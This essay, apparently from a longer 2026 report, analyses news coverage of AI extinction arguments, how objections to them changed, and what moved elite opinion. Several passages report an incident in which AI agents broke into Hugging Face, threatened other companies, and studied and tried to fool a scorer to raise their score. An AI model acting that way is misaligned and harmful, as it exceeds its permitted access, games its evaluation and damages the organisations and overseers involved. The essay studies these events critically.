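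Aaronson's "utterly failed" is the plainest admission by any of these writers, and Tetlock's experts rarely made one like it. Readers could demand such admissions more easily if writers gave dated probabilities. Wennerberg quotes one from Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year. If that hasn't happened by November 2027, he can fairly use the seventh defence in reverse and say that an outcome with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Readers would need many such forecasts from him to tell whether his probabilities are reliable.

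## What counts of news coverage show

Most news coverage of AI does not discuss human extinction. In one collection of nearly 43,000 articles from 27 countries, fewer than 3% mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. People who followed AI only through the famous letters, books and resignations would probably have guessed a much higher figure.

### Before ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier research on how the press covered AI. Several of the studies found that coverage began to rise sharply between 2014 and 2016. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings came in those years, but AI was also improving quickly, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings caused the rise.

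Researchers disagreed about the tone of AI coverage. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz reported that thirty years of New York Times coverage had been mostly optimistic. They had tracked optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. In 2020 Garvey and Maskal used software that scores the emotional tone of a text, and found no bias against AI in New York Times articles from 1956 to 2018 or in three months of articles from a wider range of outlets in 2017 and 2018. But in 2022 Nguyen and Hekman reported that coverage had grown steadily more negative through the 2010s. They had counted positive and negative words in 3,098 articles published over eleven years in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo.

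These results conflict less than they seem to. Garvey and Maskal asked whether coverage was negative overall, while Nguyen and Hekman asked how it was changing, and mostly favourable coverage can become less favourable every year. The choice of outlets and period matters too. Half of Nguyen and Hekman's outlets were technology publications, and their articles came from a decade in which reporters were learning about biased algorithms and misuse of data.

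An average can also hide two opposite trends. Fast and Horvitz found that worry about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, and so had hope for its use in medicine. If a newspaper prints more of both kinds of article, its average tone may stay the same even though its readers see the catastrophe argument more often.

A few people accounted for much of this coverage. The technology reporter Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman studied. Another team found that ten experts received 70% of the attention that American and British media gave to AI researchers over thirty years. If so few people write the stories and answer reporters' questions, newspaper coverage could change noticeably when a handful of them change their minds.

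### The six months after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues studied how news coverage of AI changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the Daily Mail. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian. The articles ran from six months before the release to six months after, and contained 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

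The researchers then used software that labels "frames", which are types of situation with standard roles. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software finds a Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. It can therefore pick out warnings without relying on a gloomy tone. The researchers chose 19 frames related to danger and compared how often they appeared in the two periods.

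At least one danger frame appeared in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% after it. The table gives the rates for six of the frames, worked out from the researchers' counts.

| Frame | Before, per 10,000 frames | After, per 10,000 frames | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | × 3.0 | Yes |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | × 1.9 | Yes |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 | × 1.4 | Yes |
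| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | × 1.3 | No |
| Destroying | 5.1 | 5.7 | × 1.1 | No |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | × 0.9 | No |

Warnings became three times as common, but the language of catastrophe did not become more common. That language is only a rough guide to coverage of the catastrophe argument, because a reporter can write about a "risk of extinction" without using a word from the Catastrophe frame. Still, if talk of extinction had driven the increase in warnings, the figures in the bottom three rows would probably have risen more.

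In a sentence with a danger frame, AI may be the danger or may protect against it, for example by catching a fraudster. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 of these sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to the "dangers" of AI, without naming any, roughly doubled.

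The number of articles grew far more than the share about danger. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, slightly more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Even sixfold is probably too high, because one of the three search terms was "ChatGPT", which could match almost no articles before the product existed. But the growth was certainly large, and it affected readers more than the change in tone did. The software found 37 warnings in the first six months and 845 in the next six.

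The study ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement on AI Risk, so it covers two months of reaction to the pause letter and almost none to the statement. Because it also treats the six months after ChatGPT's release as a single period, readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from ChatGPT itself and how much from the pause letter or Geoffrey Hinton's resignation.

In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to find a different tone in the press. They collected 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Their software rated 66% of the articles neutral and 28% positive, leaving only about 6% negative.

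One reason is that about an eighth of the articles in their collection, 3,076, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases. Xian and colleagues suggest that press releases may help explain why American local and specialised outlets were more positive than national ones. Tone is also a poor measure of how much danger an article describes. A news agency report that several hundred experts have warned of extinction may be written in neutral language. The software was also trained to judge tone from tweets, not news articles. When the researchers looked at articles on regulation and security separately, the scores were neutral to negative.

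### How much of the danger was extinction

Most studies that count news coverage of AI use a single category for "risk", which includes both faked videos of politicians and human extinction. These studies can show that the press became more worried about AI, but not whether it took the catastrophe argument more seriously.

In a narrower count, Ryazanov and colleagues looked for articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. These made up about 1.9% of the articles both before and after ChatGPT, but their number rose from 15 to 100. A newspaper reader was therefore much more likely to come across the idea in 2023, because newspapers were publishing so much more about AI.

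Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risk separately. They gathered 42,853 articles in English from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the harms each article described and sorted them into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles, and these are the percentages of those articles that mentioned each kind (an article could mention several):

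- societal harms, such as lost jobs, deception and interference in elections: 50.6%
- legal harms and violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9%
- cognitive harms, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2%
- unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people: 8.3%
- existential risk, including loss of control over AI: 7.2%
- environmental harms: 1.9%.

The figure for existential risk may be slightly too high. When the researchers tested GPT-4o against their own labels for 1,060 harms, it correctly identified 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of those it labelled existential were something else. If it made the same errors throughout, the true figure would be nearer 6%. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, nearly repeating the entry above. GPT-4o still did well in the test, presumably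 because it relied on the category's name rather than its definition.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the distraction objection tested individual readers and left open whether talk of extinction pushed other harms out of the news. For every article that mentioned existential risk, Allaham and colleagues found about seven on societal harms and between four and five on legal harms and rights. Nobody can tell from these counts what editors would have printed without the letters, but it is hard to argue that extinction displaced jobs, privacy or discrimination from the news. The environment, which Mittelstadt and Wachter had raised in May 2023, received about a quarter as much coverage as extinction, so the objection looks more plausible there.

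The count gives every mention equal weight. A front-page story about the Statement on AI Risk counts as one article, and so does a chatbot review that mentions killer robots in its last paragraph. An article that brings up extinction to mock the idea may count too. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading roughly three quarters of the articles they had identified, so papers with paywalls are probably under-represented, and many of the reviews and columns that shaped elite opinion appeared in those papers.

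European outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than North American ones, in 9.0% of articles about harms compared with 6.7%. About two thirds of the European articles in the whole collection were British. Xian and colleagues found a similar difference in emphasis. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Britain, with 31% of articles, while business was the largest in the United States, with 21%. These findings fit the slightly warmer reception that British reviewers gave to Bostrom and to Yudkowsky and Soares, although outlets can write about a danger without believing in it.

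### What each side covers

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% against 6.8%. Someone following American politics in 2025 might expect the reverse, but the researchers stopped collecting data in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and David Sacks began attacking "doomers". The coverage was consistent with public opinion in 2023, when YouGov found no sign that liberals were more afraid of extinction than conservatives.

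Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at American politics in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They collected 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period and again used GPT-4o to find and sort the harms. This time they compared 7,893 articles on harms published by 69 American outlets, using political bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Both collections came from the same news database, so they are not independent evidence.

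| Kind of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious people or governments | 36.2% | 43.1% | American outlets |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | American outlets |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | American outlets |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | American outlets |
| Existential risk | 6.8% | 9.1% | 27 countries |
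| Environmental harm alone | 2.4% | 0.7% | 27 countries |

Surprisingly, right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones did, though the two mostly described different victims. Conservative writers complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founders as people of colour, and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported that software had rejected non-white mortgage applicants, and that police had arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition system misidentified her as a carjacker. Both sides also worried about misuse, but the right feared that a government would use AI to suppress conservatives, while the left feared that AI would spread extremist content. Readers of the right-leaning outlets would have recognised Marc Andreessen's complaint about the "thought police".

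Some evidence suggests that the two sides also wrote differently about AI systems that fail or get out of hand. Allaham and colleagues quote right-leaning outlets on the possibility that AI could annihilate humankind, and left-leaning ones on chatbots whose safety rules are easy to break. But these are only examples, and the researchers did not count how often each kind appeared.

The figures for the right are less reliable than those for the left. Only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, came from outlets rated right-leaning. Another 22.6% came from outlets rated right of centre, which often covered AI differently. For instance, the right-of-centre group gave the most coverage to economic, social and environmental harm (40.2%), and the right-leaning group gave the least. Some regional figures in the 27-country study are based on very few articles. Right-leaning outlets in Australia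 and New Zealand mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles about harms, which could mean three articles out of thirteen.

The evidence for partisan differences in coverage is less clear in Britain. In 2018 Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised investment, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. Headlines leave little room for political argument, so this result is only weak evidence that the difference had disappeared.

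### Newspapers, Twitter and people who work on AI

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed the largest of these collections in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, published in October 2026. The collection contains 371,312 newspaper articles published from January 2018 to June 2024 in papers including the New York Times, the Times and the Times of India, and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users up to April 2023. They also interviewed people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

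Their software grouped words that tend to occur in similar contexts into topics, which the researchers then named. On Twitter, the topic "Existential Risk" centred on words such as "singularity", "destroy" and "wipe out". The closest topic they listed for newspapers, "X-risk Campaigns", included both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Newspapers seem to have written about extinction partly in the same terms as the campaign against killer robots, although people aiming weapons is a different problem from losing control of an AI system. A reader who learned about the danger from such articles could easily miss the second and third premises of the catastrophe argument.

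Anthis and colleagues concluded that people argue about three main questions on AI: how to build it, whether it is more like a tool or a colleague, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Few of the people they interviewed gave equal weight to the benefits and the risks. One software engineer said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

The researchers also suggest that warnings can backfire. When a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, investors may remember only that it is coming. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is good evidence that a warning has, at least once, inspired someone it was meant to restrain. It does not show that press coverage had the same effect on investors in general. Swoboda and colleagues had looked for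 such an effect on the surge in AI investment and found none.

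## Which objections lasted and which faded

In 2014 the usual objection to the catastrophe argument was that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about. By autumn 2026 critics were more likely to raise objections that don't depend on how an AI system works: that the people giving the warning had something to gain, that earlier predictions of doom had been wrong, or that China would not slow down.

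### Ten objections in five periods

In the table, "common" means that at least three prominent writers or politicians made the objection themselves in that period. "Occasional" means that one or two did, or that writers mostly reported that other people believed it. "Absent" means that none of the best-known pieces used it. The 2025 column covers both the political quarrel over Anthropic and the reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. These are rough judgements about famous episodes, so a one-step change from one column to the next may mean very little.

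| Objection | 2014 | 2015–2019 | 2023 | 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Common | Common | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
| No-mind | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
| Projection | Absent | Common | Occasional | Absent | Occasional |
| Limits | Occasional | Common | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
| No-evidence | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
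| Distraction | Occasional | Occasional | Common | Occasional | Occasional |
| Industry-interest | Absent | Occasional | Common | Common | Common |
| Sect | Absent | Occasional | Occasional | Common | Occasional |
| False-alarm | Absent | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Common |
| Race | Occasional | Absent | Occasional | Occasional | Common |

The objections in the top five rows dispute particular premises of the argument. Three of them were common between 2015 and 2019, and none has been common since. This is partly because AI researchers and psychologists wrote many of the rebuttals of the 2010s, while politicians and columnists, who rarely discuss a machine's goals, wrote many of the later ones.

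An objection can fade because evidence refuted it, because its supporters restated it in a form that is easier to defend, or because writers lost interest. Only refutation is a reason to drop an objection, and the evidence so far has refuted only parts of these.

### The timing objection

Michael Littman compared early safety work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The comparison implies that dangerous machines are a long way off and that nobody can usefully work on their safety yet. Results from 2025 and 2026 bear on both claims.

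The clearest results are in mathematics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that an AI system achieved one in July 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed sixteen months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step.

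METR measures AI models' progress on software by their "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already thought her forecast much too conservative. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is near the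 top of Cotra's range, although METR had added longer tasks since her forecast.

The measure has flaws. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. So a model's horizon could rise from three minutes to thirty far more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the models of 2026 had horizons well above that range.

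Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compared the results with a paid professional's. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In October 2025 the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of them. The figure had reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

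Human judging matters because an automated judge the center tried passed 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, while human evaluators passed about 6%. In one entry, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

Critics can fairly say that benchmarks overstate what these systems can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time with the companies' internal figures. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office work and none met the standard it expects of employees. Brand and Burnham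 (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, pointed out that even a very high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, because each project comes with a clear brief.

The evidence refutes Littman's second claim, because there are now cars to study, but it doesn't show when superintelligence might arrive. The 54 researchers who told Oren Etzioni in 2016 that it was more than 25 years away could still be right, though nobody can confirm that before 2041.

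Some sceptics have restated their objection. Williams, who calls himself a responsible sceptic, doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years. He disputes the speed and scale of the change that forecasters predict, but thinks they have the direction right. He also admits that none of his reasons is decisive, and says this uncertainty should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. This position is much better than the old one, but it gives up the old conclusion that the danger can be ignored. If the danger may only be coming more slowly than the alarmists expect, people have a reason to use the extra time.

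### Minds and drives

The objection that machines have no minds appears about as often in 2026 as in 2014, but its supporters now mean something different by it. Searle had argued that a machine would need a real, conscious motive to turn against people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face threatened other companies whether or not they were conscious, which answers the part of Searle's argument that links harm to consciousness. It doesn't affect his view of computation, because the agents' behaviour isn't evidence either way about whether they experience anything.

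That September, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender offered a more practical version in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026). They argued that the break-in was really a security failure, and that calling a model "rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right about the blame, but the company's responsibility does not change what the model did. A company's failure to keep its agents inside a test is a reason for stricter liability, and it is also evidence for the second premise, that makers cannot reliably choose a system's goals.

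The projection objection, that people who fear AI are attributing human drives to machines, had faded by 2025. Steven Pinker, Yann LeCun and Ted Chiang all used versions of it before 2020, but it appeared in none of the seventeen reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. Its decline may owe something to replies by Bostrom in 2012 and Russell in 2019, though hardly any critic said so. The best evidence against the objection came only after it had faded, in July 2026, when agents with no apparent wish to dominate anyone attacked another company's systems for the sake of a score. Pinker and LeCun were therefore right that machines need not share our drives, but wrong to find this so reassuring.

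Thorstad's more careful doubt about the third premise still holds, because breaking into a company to get a better score is far less extreme than seeking enough power to disempower everyone.

### The limits objection

AI progress has supported the limits objection in one respect. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. If intelligence were a single quantity, those longer projects should generally have been harder for AI. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

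METR's November update found that models' judgement was similarly uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models that could finish very long programming tasks were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff thought none of the designs were useful. The gap may not last, since METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

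All this supports Kevin Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions. It gives less support to his conclusion that people can stop worrying about an AI takeover, because a conflict with humans would depend on skills such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and not on others such as transcribing music.

Kelly's and Pinker's other point, that knowledge has to wait for experiments, is still largely untested. Anthropic says its newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are more relevant because somebody had to build them to find out whether they worked. But three successful designs don't show how much AI can speed up research that depends on clinical trials or particle accelerators. Defenders of the limits objection have in effect moved from denying that anything could be much smarter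 than a person to arguing that even a very smart machine would be slow to change the physical world.

### How the distraction objection lost its place

The objection that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms was the most common complaint in spring 2023 but came up only occasionally afterwards, although no evidence had refuted it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that readers were distracted, but nobody has measured how the warnings affected research budgets or ministers' time.

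The popular versions also include claims that such experiments can't test. Swoboda and colleagues record the charges that political leaders use talk of extinction to hide their failure to deal with existing AI problems, and that such talk makes an AI arms race between countries more dangerous. Someone could check the second charge by comparing what governments said about superintelligence with what they then spent on military AI.

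New capabilities have also weakened the objection, which relies on a clear line between present harms and imaginary future ones. The attack on Hugging Face was both a present harm and a small example of what people had been warned about. A regulator who forces companies to contain their agents addresses both kinds of harm. The objection remains reasonable where the two kinds of harm need different remedies, as with deepfake pornography or biased lending.

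### Objections that better AI cannot answer

The industry-interest, sect and false-alarm objections contain no prediction about what AI will be able to do, so benchmark results can't disprove them. A company's motives are the same whether its model scores 2.5% or 41.3%. Progress may even make the industry-interest objection more persuasive by raising the amount of money at stake.

The industry-interest objection would be easier to judge with evidence about people, including what executives say in private and what they give up when caution is expensive. METR got unusually close to such evidence between August and October 2026, when its researchers spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen employees. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment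 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but it means that a company that warns the public about AI also controls what evidence the public sees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.) If the company's private forecasts matched its public warnings, that would refute the charge of insincerity but not Ball's version, in which Silicon Valley sincerely believes its own myth. Testing Ball's version would require people with no stake in the industry to read the same records and draw their own conclusions.

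The sect objection implies that believers hold their views out of loyalty to a group, so they should be poor forecasters and slow to admit mistakes. They have forecast AI's abilities rather well. Williams notes that a scenario about the years up to 2026, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", has held up surprisingly well. A sect could still be right about the pace of AI and wrong about the end of the world, so a better test is whether members report results they did not expect. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 15% to 30% for the year. They changed their minds, which counts in their favour, but they became more alarmed. It would be more convincing if such people publicly became less worried after a reassuring result.

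Writers who raise the false-alarm objection usually choose their own examples. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) cited Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told the English in 1014 that the world was "nearing the end". The world did not end, but Wulfstan was preaching during a Viking invasion that had already driven King Æthelred into exile, and the king's main defence had been three days of national prayer. The example is a good reason to doubt predictions of total destruction, but it is weak evidence that frightened people have nothing to fear.

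To do better, somebody would have to collect warnings about new technologies from well-informed people and count how many came true and how many did not. None of the columnists who cited Paul Ehrlich, the Salem witch trials or climate change did this. If a predicted date passes without a disaster, that is also evidence, mainly against the people who gave the date.

Unlike these three objections, the race objection depends partly on how capable AI is. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a country stands to lose by falling behind, which helps explain why politicians relied on this objection in 2026. But more powerful AI also makes winning more dangerous if nobody can control what the winner builds. The dispute then depends on whether rivals can verify a joint slowdown, which tests of AI models can't determine.

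### El Louadi's three missing phenomena

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis stated the no-evidence objection most directly, at the end of November 2025. A month earlier, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) had used "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book to analyse the risk of extinction in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checked both works' claims against the record of 2023 to 2025. He concluded that three things the argument requires had never been observed: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and "intractable lethal misalignment".

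El Louadi separated "observable" risks, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power, from "speculative" ones, and wanted governments to deal with the observable ones. He also thought people should be more sceptical because there had been no intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good's 1965 paper. That does justify some added scepticism, but only the last few years are much of a test, because nobody expected the computers of 1975 to redesign themselves.

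His two graphs are weaker than his general point. One shows AI's error rate falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula in which more computing power brings steady improvement, so it could not have shown AI improving itself by any other means. The other graph compares rising investment, from $52 billion to $250 billion a year, with shrinking annual gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The best models were already close to the maximum score, so the gains had to shrink.

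Each of his three items looks different a year later.

| Phenomenon | Evidence from 2026 | Still unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained recursive self-improvement | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI | AI systems that develop their successors without human direction |
| Autonomous strategic awareness | Agents that organised themselves, studied the scorer and tried to fool it | A long-term plan to gain power, pursued outside a test |
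| Intractable lethal misalignment | Hundreds of agents pursuing a goal their makers did not intend | Deaths caused by a system that escaped control; a failure that researchers cannot correct |

The evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports its estimates that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled and, tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 times the old one, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted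 the analysis of bottlenecks. People were still directing the research, and about a year of faster progress is too short to call sustained.

El Louadi never defined "strategic awareness". If it means that a system recognises it is being tested and acts on that knowledge, the agents of July 2026 had it. But their shared goal was a score in one company's exercises, which is much narrower than the lasting ambitions in "AI 2027".

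The third item requires evidence that would arrive too late, because people could confirm that a misaligned system was both lethal and impossible to correct only by failing to correct it while it killed them. A fairer test would be whether smaller failures of the same kind had occurred. By late 2026 some had, though they do not show how bad a larger failure would be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

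The claim that the argument rests only on stories and analogies is therefore no longer true of the second premise and only partly true of the third. It still holds for the fourth premise, that humans would lose, because nobody has seen an AI system keep control of anything important against people determined to take it back. El Louadi allowed that the record up to 2025 did not rule out later acceleration, and said that "concrete, replicable evidence" would change the proper scholarly view. Much of METR's evidence does not yet meet that standard, because outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has withheld.

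## What moved elite opinion, and when

Writers who changed their minds about AI usually gave a reason, such as GPT-3's abilities or the break-in at Hugging Face. These reasons don't explain why so many commentators took up the catastrophe argument in the same few weeks of spring 2023, and again in September 2026. The dates can help identify what did, because each possible cause should have had its effect at a different time.

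### Six explanations

1. If visible capability moves commentators, they should change soon after a striking new system appears, whether or not anyone issues a warning.
2. If testimony from insiders moves them, they should change after resignations and open letters, even when there is no new system to talk about.
3. If harmful incidents move them, little should have changed before July 2026, because nothing on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in had happened.
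4. If politicians move them, commentary should follow hearings and speeches, and die down when politicians lose interest.
5. If public opinion moves them, the polls should change first.
6. If new commentators are replacing old ones, the change should be gradual, and people who have written about AI for years should hardly move.

A well-known theory supports the explanation about politicians. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" their coverage to official debate, treating a view as respectable if powerful officials are arguing for it and mostly ignoring it otherwise. He tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of American funding for the Contras, the rebels in Nicaragua. He also recalled asking the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw why the network had virtually dropped El Salvador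 after 1984, when Congress stopped arguing about it. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

Bennett limited his claim to everyday news from leading news organisations. He wrote that views outside the range officials express do appear, but usually in stories about protests or lawbreaking, which make the people who hold them look bad. The theory mostly doesn't cover book reviews, so the respectful reception of Bostrom in 2014, when hardly any politician had mentioned superintelligence, isn't evidence against it.

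### Six dates

| Event | Did commentary move within about three months? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | No clear change | Capability was not enough |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | No clear change | Capability was not enough |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Far more coverage, but the catastrophe argument became prominent only in the fourth month | Capability drew attention to AI in general |
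| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Yes, within days, though many responses were hostile | Testimony mattered |
| Insiders' warnings, 2024 | Little change | Testimony was not enough |
| Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Yes, within days | Testimony mattered, after an incident and rapid progress |

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The match was famous, but it does not seem to have made prominent sceptics reconsider. Oren Etzioni's survey of doubtful AI researchers dates from the same month, and Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker published their best-known dismissals over the next two years.

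GPT-3 had even less effect at first, perhaps because OpenAI gave access only to selected developers. Scott Aaronson and Douglas Hofstadter were discussing what it meant for their views in 2022, two years after its release. The British public didn't react much either. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, but only in 2023, after six years of asking. The verdicts on AlphaGo and GPT-3 are the weakest in the table because they rest on a lack of known converts rather than a count of articles.

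The causes are hardest to separate in spring 2023, when GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the Statement on AI Risk came within eleven weeks. Comparing headlines helps a little. Between the pause letter and the statement, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4, yet the New York Times's headlines shifted from Musk to the danger itself. Something other than capability must have caused that change, and it could have been the insiders, the senators or the wording of the statement.

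Insiders kept warning of the danger in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May and publicly complained that the company was putting products before safety. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October and used the attention to repeat his fears. Neither event started anything like the argument of the previous spring. Testimony alone doesn't easily explain why Jacob Coxon, a much less senior researcher than Leike, had so much more effect on commentators in 2026.

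The most likely reason is that Coxon spoke after the break-in at Hugging Face. But METR had published its account of the break-in in August, and the panic began only with the resignation in September. Coxon's testimony therefore seems to have set off the panic, while the break-in gave writers such as Ezra Klein and Andrew Day an event to base their arguments on. Nobody can tell how much effect either would have had without the other. AI capabilities were also rising fast that summer, which Amodei gave as one of his reasons for speaking.

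Across the whole table, commentators' opinions moved when insiders raised an alarm about something the public had recently seen. In 2016 the public had something to see, but the best-known AI researchers were mostly telling people not to worry. In 2024 insiders raised an alarm, but no new product had surprised ordinary users as ChatGPT had. This rule is plausible, but with six events and only two clear movements, it would be easy to find one that fits by luck.

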